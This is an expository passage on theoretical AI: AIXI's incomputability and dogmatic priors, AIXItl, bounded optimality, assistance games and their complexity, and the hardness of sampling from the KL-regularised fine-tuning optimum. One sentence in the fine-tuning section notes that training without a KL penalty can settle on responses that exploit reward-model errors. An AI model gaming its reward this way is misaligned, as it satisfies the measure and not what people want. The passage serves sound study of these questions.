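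*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program computes AIXI's policy, whichever programming language is used to measure program lengths. Suppose one did. A second program could then use it to generate a hostile environment, which gives reward 0 while the agent follows the policy and reward 1 at every step after the agent first departs from it. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight w above 0. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, so in this environment the value it expects, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls towards 0 and eventually below w. But departing from the policy would be worth at least w, because the hostile environment still fits everything AIXI has seen. The policy is therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption that it was AIXI's.

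If AIXI has a fixed lifetime of, say, ten steps, it has only finitely many distinct policies, so the best one is a finite table and some program prints it. But no single program can take the lifetime as input and always return the right table.

### Coming within ε of AIXI

Leike and Hutter call a policy ε-optimal if, after every history, its value is less than ε below the best possible value. They also ask whether a policy is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one. A user can stop the program at any time, but the program doesn't indicate whether it has settled.

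| Problem | Exact optimum | Within ε |
|---|---|---|
| One known, computable environment that never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI with Hutter's original infinite-horizon value | Not limit computable for some programming languages | Not limit computable for some programming languages |
| AIXI with the revised value | Not computable for any language | Limit computable, but not computable for some languages |

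*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) described AIXI as limit computable. Leike and Hutter found two obstacles. One is that two actions can have exactly the same value. Either action will do, but a program that only has ever-better estimates of their values may never establish that they are equal. Accepting an error of ε removes this problem.

The other obstacle is that Hutter's original infinite-horizon formula counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues with no further rewards. The second action has the higher value under the original formula. Leike and Hutter's revised value counts every reward the agent receives, so the first action has the higher value. With this revision, an ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable.

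That is still weaker than an algorithm that finishes. For some programming languages, most of AIXI's weight falls on an environment where one action gives a certain reward of 1/2 and another gives a reward of 1 if a particular program eventually stops. If the program never stops, the second action ends the environment without that reward. Computing any policy within 1/9 of the best would require determining which programs stop, which is undecidable.

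The first row of the table shows how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. If there is a single known environment that never ends, and the discount is computable, a planner can ignore the distant future. It can do the same in discounted POMDPs, whose exact value problem is also undecidable. The computation may still take far too long.

### An optimum that depends on the programming language

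A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so AIXI's weights do too. This matters little for pure prediction. Changing the language changes the number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant, because the predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed. That argument doesn't apply to an agent, which sees only the results of the actions it takes.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this difference to build a *dogmatic prior*. For any computable policy π, they add an environment that behaves like the original mixture while the agent follows π but permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from it. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiply all the original weights by ε/2. At ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% confident that departing from π would end all future reward. Following π never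 tests this belief, because the added environment and the original mixture behave identically until the agent departs. AIXI therefore sticks to π as long as the expected reward from following π, under the original weights, is more than 1% of the maximum.

Suppose that under π, the household assistant alternates between tidying the desk and leaving it alone, whatever the owner's looks suggest. Over ten evenings this earns 5 points, while following the majority of looks earns about 8.7 on average. An AIXI with this dogmatic prior would keep alternating. The language behind the prior can still be close to an ordinary one, since at ε = 0.01 its programs need only 7 extra bits to simulate the original language.

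These priors also undermine a proposed measure of intelligence. The Legg–Hutter score is a policy's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior, which gives every such environment some weight. *From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as the upper bound of this measure, which holds if the score and the agent use the same weights. Leike and Hutter prove that when the weights differ, an AIXI agent can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and that any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of weights.

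They also show that every policy meets another standard, *Pareto optimality*. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. No rival can do this, because for any rival there is a computable environment that rewards the original policy and punishes the rival where the two first differ.

Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard but recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its beliefs and acts as if that environment were real. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent whose average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero in every computable environment, whatever the prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit-computable agent based on BayesExp. But BayesExp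 sometimes has to explore in ways it knows are probably very damaging or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because the shortfall is zero once no action can do any good. A designer who wants AIXI's kind of optimality therefore has to choose a prior or an exploration rule, and the definition of the optimum does not determine that choice.

### AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle

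Hutter's AIXItl limits the search to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. It works as follows:

1. Before acting, it generates every possible proof up to a chosen length. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their own future reward.
2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. At each step, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps each. Each one proposes an action and states how much reward it expects.
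4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

The proof requirement keeps AIXItl from selecting a program because of an inflated performance estimate. It also limits AIXItl's guarantee to programs with a short proof that they don't overestimate their performance. A program that acts well but lacks such a proof is excluded, and one that gives a low estimate loses to a worse program with a higher provable estimate.

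The computation time per action grows as t · 2^l. For l = 1,000 bits, which is 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10^301. A computer running 10^18 steps a second would need about 10^283 seconds for each action, even with t = 1. The search for proofs takes additional time, typically much more, because a proof about a program is usually far longer than the program. With proofs of 2,000 bits, there are about 10^602 candidates to check.

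AIXItl's code is short, and its length grows only with the logarithms of the time and length limits. So a short, explicit program can meet an optimality guarantee and still be useless. Hutter concedes that the construction seems to have moved the AI problem "just to a different level", but he considers it progress to have reduced the problem to a purely computational question.

### The best program for a given machine

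Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose aiming instead for the best program a computer can run. A *perfectly rational* agent, in their terms, always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. Working out that action takes time, and the world changes meanwhile. A chess program that searches to the end of the game will find the right move, but may take 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock.

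Their alternative is *bounded optimality*. For a machine M and a set of environments E with known probabilities, a bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs the program, including any delays. A finite memory can hold only finitely many different programs, so at least one of them is best. Russell and Subramanian give the example of tournament chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2^26 bits, which allows 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits.

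"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" constructs such agents for a simple class of problems. Its example is a mail sorter that must read each postcode before the next letter arrives. The sorter has several reading rules, each with a running time and an accuracy, and uses the most accurate rule it has finished when time runs out. Suppose the rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have accuracies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second rule finishes in time with probability 0.3, so running it alone gives an average accuracy of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule gives 0.25, and no other sequence does better.

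In a simulation that used 40 neural networks as rules, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% at the most productive speed, with no extra computing power. The 40 networks have about a trillion subsets, but dynamic programming can find the best sequence in roughly a million steps.

### Moving the difficulty from acting to designing

The mail sorter is easy to design because its programs are only sequences of ready-made rules. Even so, the general algorithm's running time depends on the rules' total running time, which can be exponential in the length of the problem's description. Russell and Subramanian report a proof by John Binder that any algorithm looking up the deadline probabilities one at a time needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case. Rounding the times gives a nearly optimal sequence in polynomial time.

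For programs in general, the designer has to search all 2^n programs of n bits. Limiting the size of the candidates does not make the search easy, as Mundhenk's theorem on small POMDP policies showed for a closely related problem. If the machine had unlimited memory, Rice's theorem would also rule out a general test of what programs do.

The designer could look for the best design procedure that a given computer can run, but someone would then have to find that procedure, which raises the same problem again. Russell and Subramanian raise a similar objection to an earlier proposal, *metalevel rationality*, in which an agent chooses the best sequence of computations before each decision. Making that choice also takes time and is often harder than the original decision. Under bounded optimality, the running agent doesn't have to make this choice, but the designer still has to find the best program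 for it to run.

The move still has practical value, because a designer can spend months on a program that then makes millions of quick decisions. But it does not make the best program easy to find or help anyone recognise it. A developer who had the best 8-megabyte chess program would have to show that no other program of that size was better to know that it was the best.

Programs that nearly match AIXI are an extreme example of good programs that exist but are hard to find. Leike and Hutter prove that a computable policy can come as close as desired to AIXI's expected reward by storing AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, 459 steps are enough to come within 1% of the maximum possible reward. With two possible percepts per step, the table would need about 10^138 entries, and proving that it exists does not provide a way to fill it in.

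### Allowing for a faster machine

Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve for larger classes of programs, so they also define an asymptotic version. A program l is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every complexity n > n₀,

V\*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, E).

Here kM is a machine k times as fast as M, or with k times as much memory, and V\* is the worst result over environments of complexity n. The program must match every other program on hard enough problems when its machine is better by a fixed factor.

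This tolerance lets one program work for many deadlines. Suppose a designer has the best program for each deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. If these programs run in order, the 8-second one finishes after at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. So before 4 seconds have passed, the combined program has a result as good as any that the original machine could produce in 8. The same argument works at every later stage, so a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline, provided the program receives a signal when time runs out. The designer still needs a separate program for each fixed deadline.

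The constant k is convenient, but it is also a weakness because Russell and Subramanian's definition sets no limit on it. They say they would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program unless k were enormous. But AIXItl's factor of 2^l is also a constant once l is fixed, so their definition cannot exclude designs that need 10^301 times as much computing power.

### Is bounded optimality the right standard?

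The best argument for bounded optimality is that a standard should be achievable by some agent. An essay published by Edge gives the example of a pedestrian in the path of a car, where deciding to pull the person clear is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. Bounded optimality also applies to what designers control, since they choose the program and the program determines the actions. It also takes account of the agent's own computation. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AIXI's ideal does not, and so omits the computation saved by doing work once and reusing the result.

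However, the definition of bounded optimality needs a fixed machine and known probabilities for the environments, so new hardware can change which program is best. A designer who took the probabilities from AIXI's universal prior would bring back much of the incomputability, because scoring a program would again mean averaging over every computable environment. Russell and Subramanian themselves acknowledge that bounded optimality "may turn out" to be inadequate as a theoretical framework.

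Bounded optimality is also limited as a standard for alignment because the utility function comes from outside the agent, and the standard inherits any flaws in that function. It also compares a program only with others that the same machine can run. If the household assistant's machine could not register the owner's looks, no program could do better than guessing. Every program would then be bounded-optimal, including one that never tidied for an owner who wanted a tidy desk. Adding a camera and a counter would make better programs possible, so someone who cares about the owner would do better to question the choice of machine than to look for its best program.

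## Theorems on a helper that must infer what a person wants

So far the household assistant's owner has been part of the environment, but a real owner could choose to act in ways that make the preference clearer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game that allows for this. Researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*.

### The game and its optimal pair

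The game has a set S of world states, sets A_H and A_R of actions for the person and the robot, and a set Θ of possible preferences. It runs as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a preference θ from a distribution that both players know. Only the person sees θ.
2. At each step, both players see the current state and choose actions.
3. Both earn the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and each sees what the other did. The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions, but not on past rewards.
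4. The world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and both actions.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player. The optimal pair has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

This pair is an attractive alignment target because nobody has to write the person's preferences into the robot. The robot's objective is to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. If its owner drinks coffee every morning, the robot should learn to make coffee for the owner, not to want coffee for itself. Because they share a reward, the person also has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without a designer adding either as a separate goal.

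Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the teaching with a game about office supplies. The person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At θ = 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would take two staples as a sign of a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the optimal pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumed the person was acting as if alone would expect one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

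However, the optimal pair specifies what both players should do, and a developer controls only one of them. Suppose the owner can leave a lamp on or off to show whether to tidy. "On means tidy" and "off means tidy" both work perfectly if the owner and the assistant follow the same convention, but if they follow different ones, the assistant gets it wrong every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program both players in reality, and they leave this coordination problem to later work.

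### Reducing two planners to one

Planning for several agents that share a reward but see different signals is harder than planning for one. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

The proof uses a game in which two agents each see a random position on a grid and name a tile for it, without communicating. They lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to one valid tiling, for example because the positions are neighbours and the tiles don't match. A single agent that saw both positions could pick a matching pair, but separate agents can be sure of losing nothing only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Forty coin flips are enough to pick two positions on a grid of 1,024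 by 1,024, so a short problem can require a plan for about a million cells. Even a basic two-agent decision problem is NP-hard once one agent has at least two actions and the other at least three, according to a proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis cited in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011).

Assistance games are easier because the robot sees nothing that the person doesn't, and the person's only private information is their preference, θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a *decision rule*, which lists an action for each possible preference. The person takes the action listed for their true preference, and that action gives the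 coordinator evidence about θ.

The hidden state of this POMDP consists of the world state and the preference, so there are |S|·|Θ| hidden states. In a general decentralised problem, the hidden state would also have to include each agent's past observations, and the number of possible observation histories grows exponentially with time. The reduction also shows that an optimal robot can choose its actions using only the current state and its belief about θ.

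The difficulty is that the coordinator has |A_H|^|Θ|·|A_R| actions to choose from at every step, as Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With 5 human actions and 10 possible preferences, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 decision rules for the person. If the robot also has 5 actions, the coordinator has about 49 million options, and each additional preference multiplies that number by five.

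### Optimising for each preference separately

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through the decision rules. Fix the robot's plan, including how it will respond to each human action. Let Q(θ, a) be the value of action a to a person with preference θ, given that plan, and let b(θ) be the probability of θ. The best decision rule δ then satisfies

max_δ Σ_θ b(θ) Q(θ, δ(θ)) = Σ_θ b(θ) max_a Q(θ, a).

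The two sides are equal because each term on the left depends only on the rule's entry for that preference, so a planner can choose the entries one at a time. With 5 actions and 10 preferences, the planner compares 50 values for each robot plan and world state instead of searching 9,765,625 rules. Malik and colleagues build this step into the Bellman update, the calculation that dynamic programming repeats for each decision. They prove that the result is still optimal and that the change reduces the time and memory needed for each round of planning by a factor on the order of |A_H|^|Θ|.

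The test was a cooking game in which the robot has to work out which recipe the person wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new method took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new method handled six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

The planner still must search over the robot's plans, and their number grows with the horizon as quickly as in other POMDPs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes planning with the improved update as still intractable while a robot is operating. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues proved that helping someone with a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete even when the outcome of every action is certain. They treat the person as part of the environment, so the difficulty in their model does not come from the person's decision rules.

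### What the method assumes about people

The basic update assumes that the person knows θ and the robot's plan, and always takes the best action given both. Malik and colleagues relax the last assumption with an update that also works if the person's choices follow any known rule based on the values Q(θ, a). One such rule is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), so better actions are more likely but mistakes happen. At β = 2, a person choosing between actions worth 1 and 0.5 would take the better one 73% of the time.

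The robot's plan is then optimal for people who actually follow that rule. In simulations with four recipes, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the simulated person chose actions with the robot's learning in mind. When the person acted as if alone, success fell to about 70%, or about 40% if the person also made mistakes. Malik and colleagues also found some evidence that real people teach a robot this way, in a small pilot study they call very preliminary.

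People may also not know their own preferences yet. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a person who learns what is rewarding by trying options, while the robot helping them sees only their choices. They found that people who do better alone don't necessarily do better with help, because someone who does worse alone can be easier to help if their choices reveal more about the rewards.

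### When one action can reveal the preference

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of games that are easy to solve exactly. In its example, a person and a robot each add one block to a half-built structure. One goal needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. A robot that assumes the person acts as if alone learns little from a block at the side, since that move suits both goals. If the robot initially gives the first goal probability b, a side block raises this only to 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one third, the raised probability is still below one half, so a person who wants the first structure has no way to get it.

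A robot that expects the person to teach can treat a side block as a signal for the first goal and a top block as a signal for the second. Both signals are also useful moves, so the person and robot do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The paper calls a game *action-separable* if this kind of reasoning gives every goal its own signals and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. Once a computer has the values for a robot that knows the goal, it can check this condition and find the optimal pair in time proportional to |Θ|·|A_H|·|A_R|.

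But a game with 5 human actions and 10 preferences cannot be action-separable, because there are not enough actions to go round.

### A repeated game with too few signals

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which the person may have too few signals. Solvers such as *AssistanceZero* (2025) perform well in experiments but have no proven guarantee of how close they get to the optimum. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove such guarantees for a simpler game that repeats for T rounds. A sequence of preferences, θ_1, …, θ_T, is fixed before the first round. In round t, the person sees θ_t and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing the action but not the preference. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the household assistant, this assistant sees the reward it earned, though not what other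 responses would have earned.

They measure performance by *assistance regret*:

α · max Σ_t r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − Σ_t r(π_H^t, π_A^t; θ_t).

The maximum is over all fixed pairs of policies, chosen with hindsight, and π_H^t and π_A^t are the policies that the players use in round t. The number α is the share of the best pair's reward that the players have to match. Suppose the best pair would have earned 900 points over 1,000 rounds and the players earned 600. Their regret is 300 at α = 1, but at α = 0.632 the benchmark is about 569 points and their regret is about −31.

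If the person has one of 10 possible preferences and each player has 5 actions, there are about 30.5 billion pairs of policies. A planner can match each assistant policy with the person's best response to it, as in the method of Malik and colleagues, and then has only the 5^5 = 3,125 assistant policies to search. But that number still grows exponentially with the number of actions the person can take.

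### Why efficient algorithms cannot guarantee more than 63%

Suppose the owner has one of ten equally likely wishes for how a room should look, and can signal it only by leaving a lamp on or off. The assistant can arrange the room in three ways. Arrangement A suits wishes 1 to 5, B suits wishes 6 to 10, and C suits wishes 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8.

A greedy planner first picks the arrangement that satisfies the most wishes, which is C with six. It then adds the one that satisfies the most remaining wishes. A and B would each add two, for a total of eight out of ten. The best plan assigns A to one lamp setting and B to the other, and satisfies all ten. The greedy planner falls short because C overlaps with both A and B, and once C takes one of the two lamp settings, no arrangement for the other can satisfy all the wishes C misses.

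The *maximum coverage problem* is to choose k sets that together cover as many elements as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn any instance of it into an assistance game, as in the lamp example. The elements become preferences, the sets become the assistant's responses, and the person gets k actions that serve only as signals. The reward is 1 if the chosen set contains the current preference and 0 otherwise. Because the assistant sees only k signals, its policy uses at most k sets, and the person can signal one that contains the current preference whenever there is one. The expected reward of the best pair of policies therefore equals the largest share of elements that k sets can cover.

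If some k sets cover every element, k greedy choices cover at least 1 − 1/e of the elements, or about 63%. The k sets also cover whatever remains after any number of greedy choices, so at least one of them covers at least 1/k of the remainder, and the next greedy choice covers at least as much. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the elements are left, which is 25% for k = 2, 33% for k = 5 and never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

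Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a larger share is NP-hard, because it is NP-hard even to distinguish instances where k sets cover everything from instances where no k sets cover much more than 63%. Computing a pair of policies with a better guarantee is therefore NP-hard too, even when the planner knows all the rewards and how likely each preference is.

To extend this to learning, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suppose that some efficient algorithm has low regret for an α above 1 − 1/e. They run it on random preferences from a coverage instance and calculate the expected reward of every pair of policies it tries. If k sets cover everything, there is a fixed chance that some pair scores clearly above 63%. If no k sets cover much more than 63%, no pair can score that high. Checking for such a pair would therefore be a fast randomised test that never wrongly answers "yes". RP is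 the class of problems with such tests, so the algorithm cannot exist unless RP = NP. RP ≠ NP is at least as strong an assumption as P ≠ NP, because RP contains P.

### Algorithms that reach the limit

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that match this limit. They begin with a central planner that chooses both players' policies and treats an assistant policy as a set of pairs, each matching one human action with one response. The set is worth as much as its best pair for the current preference, because the person can choose which action to take. This value is *submodular*, meaning that adding a given pair never helps more after the set has grown.

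When the person's actions affect the reward, greedy choice guarantees only half of the best value. The planner instead gives every pair a fractional weight, improves the weights after each round with standard optimisation methods, and picks a policy at random according to the weights. This random choice can lose up to 1/e of the value. Suppose that for each of two human actions, a suitable response has weight 1/2. The weights add up to 1, so the preference counts as fully satisfied in the fractional plan, but two independent draws both miss with probability 1/4. With k actions and weights of 1/k, all k draws miss with probability (1 − 1/k)^k, the same expression as for greedy choice.

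Without central control, the person runs the planner and follows the human's half of its policy. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action, which adjusts the assistant's responses to the rewards it sees. The assistant falls behind whenever the planner changes policy, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a planner that changes only about √T times in T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The total shortfall from 63% of the best pair's reward then grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round tends to zero.

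If the players agree on a code in advance, the shortfall over T rounds grows only as about √T, which is the best possible rate. Whenever the planner changes policy, the person alerts the assistant by playing a prearranged random string of actions, then spells out the assistant's new policy. If each player has five actions and the game lasts a million rounds, the alert takes 18 rounds and the policy takes 5.

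These guarantees are far from describing a practical assistant. With five actions each, and taking the unstated constant as 1, the T^(3/4) bound rules nothing out until after more than a trillion rounds, although actual learning could be much faster. A bigger problem is that the guarantee requires the person to run an optimisation algorithm over all their past preferences and follow its output, so it does not cover someone who simply acts naturally.

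Guaranteeing 63% of the best possible reward is also much weaker than near-alignment. If the best pair earns 1 point per round, the guarantee allows an average shortfall of 0.37. The guarantee depends, too, on where the reward scale starts. If leaving the room alone earns 0.9 and the best arrangement earns 1, an assistant that does nothing already exceeds 63%.

### Where the hardness result applies

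The theorem is a worst-case result and requires the number of signals to grow. With two signals and 1,000 possible responses, a computer can try all million assistant policies. The coverage problem also disappears if the person can name every preference without penalty. People who can describe what they want in words may often come close to this, as long as they know what they want and the assistant understands their words as they do.

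Each round consists of one action and one response, and the state of the world does not carry over to the next. In the original assistance game, a single preference lasts throughout and early actions can change what is possible later. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions under a fixed preference as an open problem. The 63% guarantee therefore does not apply, for example, to an assistant that spends a month renovating a house for one owner.

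The algorithms also require the preferences to be fixed in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give a counterexample in which the preferences respond to the players' behaviour. Suppose there are three preferences and two signals, and the reward is 1 if the assistant identifies the preference. With hindsight, some fixed pair of policies would succeed in at least two thirds of rounds. But because the players randomise independently, in every round there is a preference that they have at most a 50% chance of communicating. An adversary who knows their algorithms can always choose that preference. The players then fall short of the best fixed pair by at least one sixth of a point per round on average, however long they play.

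This example does not rule out a 63% guarantee, since 63% of two thirds is 42%. With four or more signals and one more preference than signals, the same argument rules it out, because 63% of four fifths is just over one half. Real owners are rarely adversaries, but their preferences can change in response to what an assistant has done, and the guarantee does not cover that.

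## Theorems on learning when data suffice but computing time does not

The learners in assistance games start from scratch, whereas developers of language models fine-tune a *base model*, a pretrained model that already writes fluent text, to earn a higher reward. The usual fine-tuning objective has a single best policy with an exact formula, but generating even one response from that policy can take an impractical amount of computing.

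### The exact optimum of fine-tuning

For a prompt x, a policy π gives each response y a probability π(y|x). If π_ref is the base model's policy, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of π's responses. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this penalty, training can settle on a few high-scoring responses that exploit errors in the reward model.

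To find the optimum, let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and define

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Putting this into the objective for a given prompt turns it into

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π\*. So π\* is the only optimal policy, and any other policy falls short by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

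Suppose good replies get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, and the base model gives a good reply 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of a good reply by e^10, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to 99.6%. If the base model gives a good reply only once in a million draws, the optimal policy gives one just 2.2% of the time, so a policy can be optimal for this objective and still usually give bad replies.

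### Why a formula is not a sampler

Using the formula directly requires computing Z, a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) notes that Z is generally intractable, so nobody can sample from π\* directly.

Rejection sampling avoids computing Z. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a computer draws a response from the base model and keeps it with probability exp((r − 1)/β). Otherwise it discards the response and draws again. The kept responses follow π\* exactly, but each one takes an average of e^(1/β)/Z draws. Since Z is at least 1, this average is at most e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. At one draw a second, a single kept response could take six hours at β = 0.1 and 15 years at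 β = 0.05.

The number of draws needed approaches this limit only when good responses are extremely rare. If 1% of the base model's responses are good, about 100 draws are enough. If one in a million is good, the average is about 21,600 draws at β = 0.1 and about a million at β = 0.05.

A better sampler can't always avoid long computing times. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that generating a string that meets an easily checked condition can be NP-hard, even when the base distribution is very simple. Sampling from π\* can be hard for the same reason. Suppose the base model writes 30 random bits, each giving the value of a true-or-false variable, and the reward is 1 if those values satisfy a 3-SAT formula. If only one assignment satisfies the formula, then at β = 1/30, π\* gives that assignment 99.99% of the probability. A fast sampler that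 worked for every such problem, with any number of variables, would therefore solve 3-SAT.

Some problems have enough structure that the optimum can be computed efficiently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) considers a base model in which each token depends only on the previous one, with a reward that is a sum over pairs of adjacent tokens. A backward recursion, much like dynamic programming, gives the optimum. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and 100 steps, it takes about 100 million multiplications.

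In a general language model, the same shortcut would require knowing, for every partial response, the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model might finish it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that knowing these averages exactly would allow efficient sampling one token at a time. But the 3-SAT example implies that computing them is hard in some cases.

Developers therefore use approximate methods such as PPO, a training algorithm that repeatedly samples replies and adjusts the model towards those with higher rewards. They also can't easily tell how far the result falls short of the optimum, because the best achievable value, β log Z, is hard to estimate from samples. Suppose one reply in a million is good and β = 0.05. The best value is then about 0.31, but a sample of 1,000 replies from the base model would almost certainly contain no good ones and give an estimate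 of 0, making the base model appear optimal before any further training.

### Coverage and the cost of learning

So far the reward function has been known. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study a learner that must discover the reward function by drawing responses and asking for their rewards. They count reward queries separately from draws because a query may need a person or a slow proof checker, while a draw needs only computing time.

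Their measure of coverage is the largest ratio between the optimum and the base model,

C = max π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), over all prompts x and responses y.

A small C means good coverage. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, C is at most e^(1/β). If some response earns a reward of 1, C for a single prompt equals the average number of draws in rejection sampling.

Foster and colleagues assume that differences in reward are a weighted sum of d features, which the learner sees whenever it draws a response. They prove that a learner must either ask for the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses or, up to a constant factor, make at least

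min{e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C}

draws in the worst case. The proof hides one good response among many worthless ones. The learner can keep drawing from the base model until the good response turns up, which takes about C draws, or it can search for the right feature weights, which takes exponentially many attempts as d grows.

With enough features, and ignoring the constant, this bound is about 150 draws at β = 0.1 and 22,000 at β = 0.05. Each figure is the square root of the worst-case number of draws for rejection sampling at the same β. The theorem does not depend on P ≠ NP or any similar assumption, because it bounds the number of draws rather than the number of computing steps.

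The number of reward queries, by contrast, does not have to depend on coverage. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm, XPO, that needs on the order of d²/ε² queries to come within ε of the optimum, no matter how poor the base model is. But XPO has to solve a difficult optimisation problem at every step, and nobody had shown how to do that efficiently.

### Proper and improper algorithms

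Foster and colleagues call an algorithm *proper* if it draws every response it submits for a reward from a policy of the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β),

where φ(x, y) lists the response's features and θ their weights. An *improper* algorithm can choose the responses it submits in other ways. The definition concerns only how an algorithm explores, so the policy it finally returns can have any form. XPO is proper, and so is any method that picks its next exploring policy by minimising a training loss over this family.

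They then give an improper algorithm, SpannerSampling, which works as follows:

1. It draws pairs of responses from the base model. It asks for their rewards only if the difference between their features points in a direction that earlier pairs do not cover well.
2. It estimates the feature weights from all the rewards collected so far.
3. It uses rejection sampling to draw a response that the estimate favours, ignoring the estimate where the pairs from step 1 provide too little information.
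4. It gets the reward for that response and one drawn from the base model, then repeats steps 2 and 3.

Step 1 uses more draws so that it needs fewer reward queries. With 20 features and no noise, 20 pairs that differ in independent directions would determine all the weights, even if it took a million draws to find them. The number of reward queries therefore does not depend on C, while the number of draws grows in proportion to it. The finished policy also needs about C draws for each response, so the algorithm is practical only if the base model already has good coverage.

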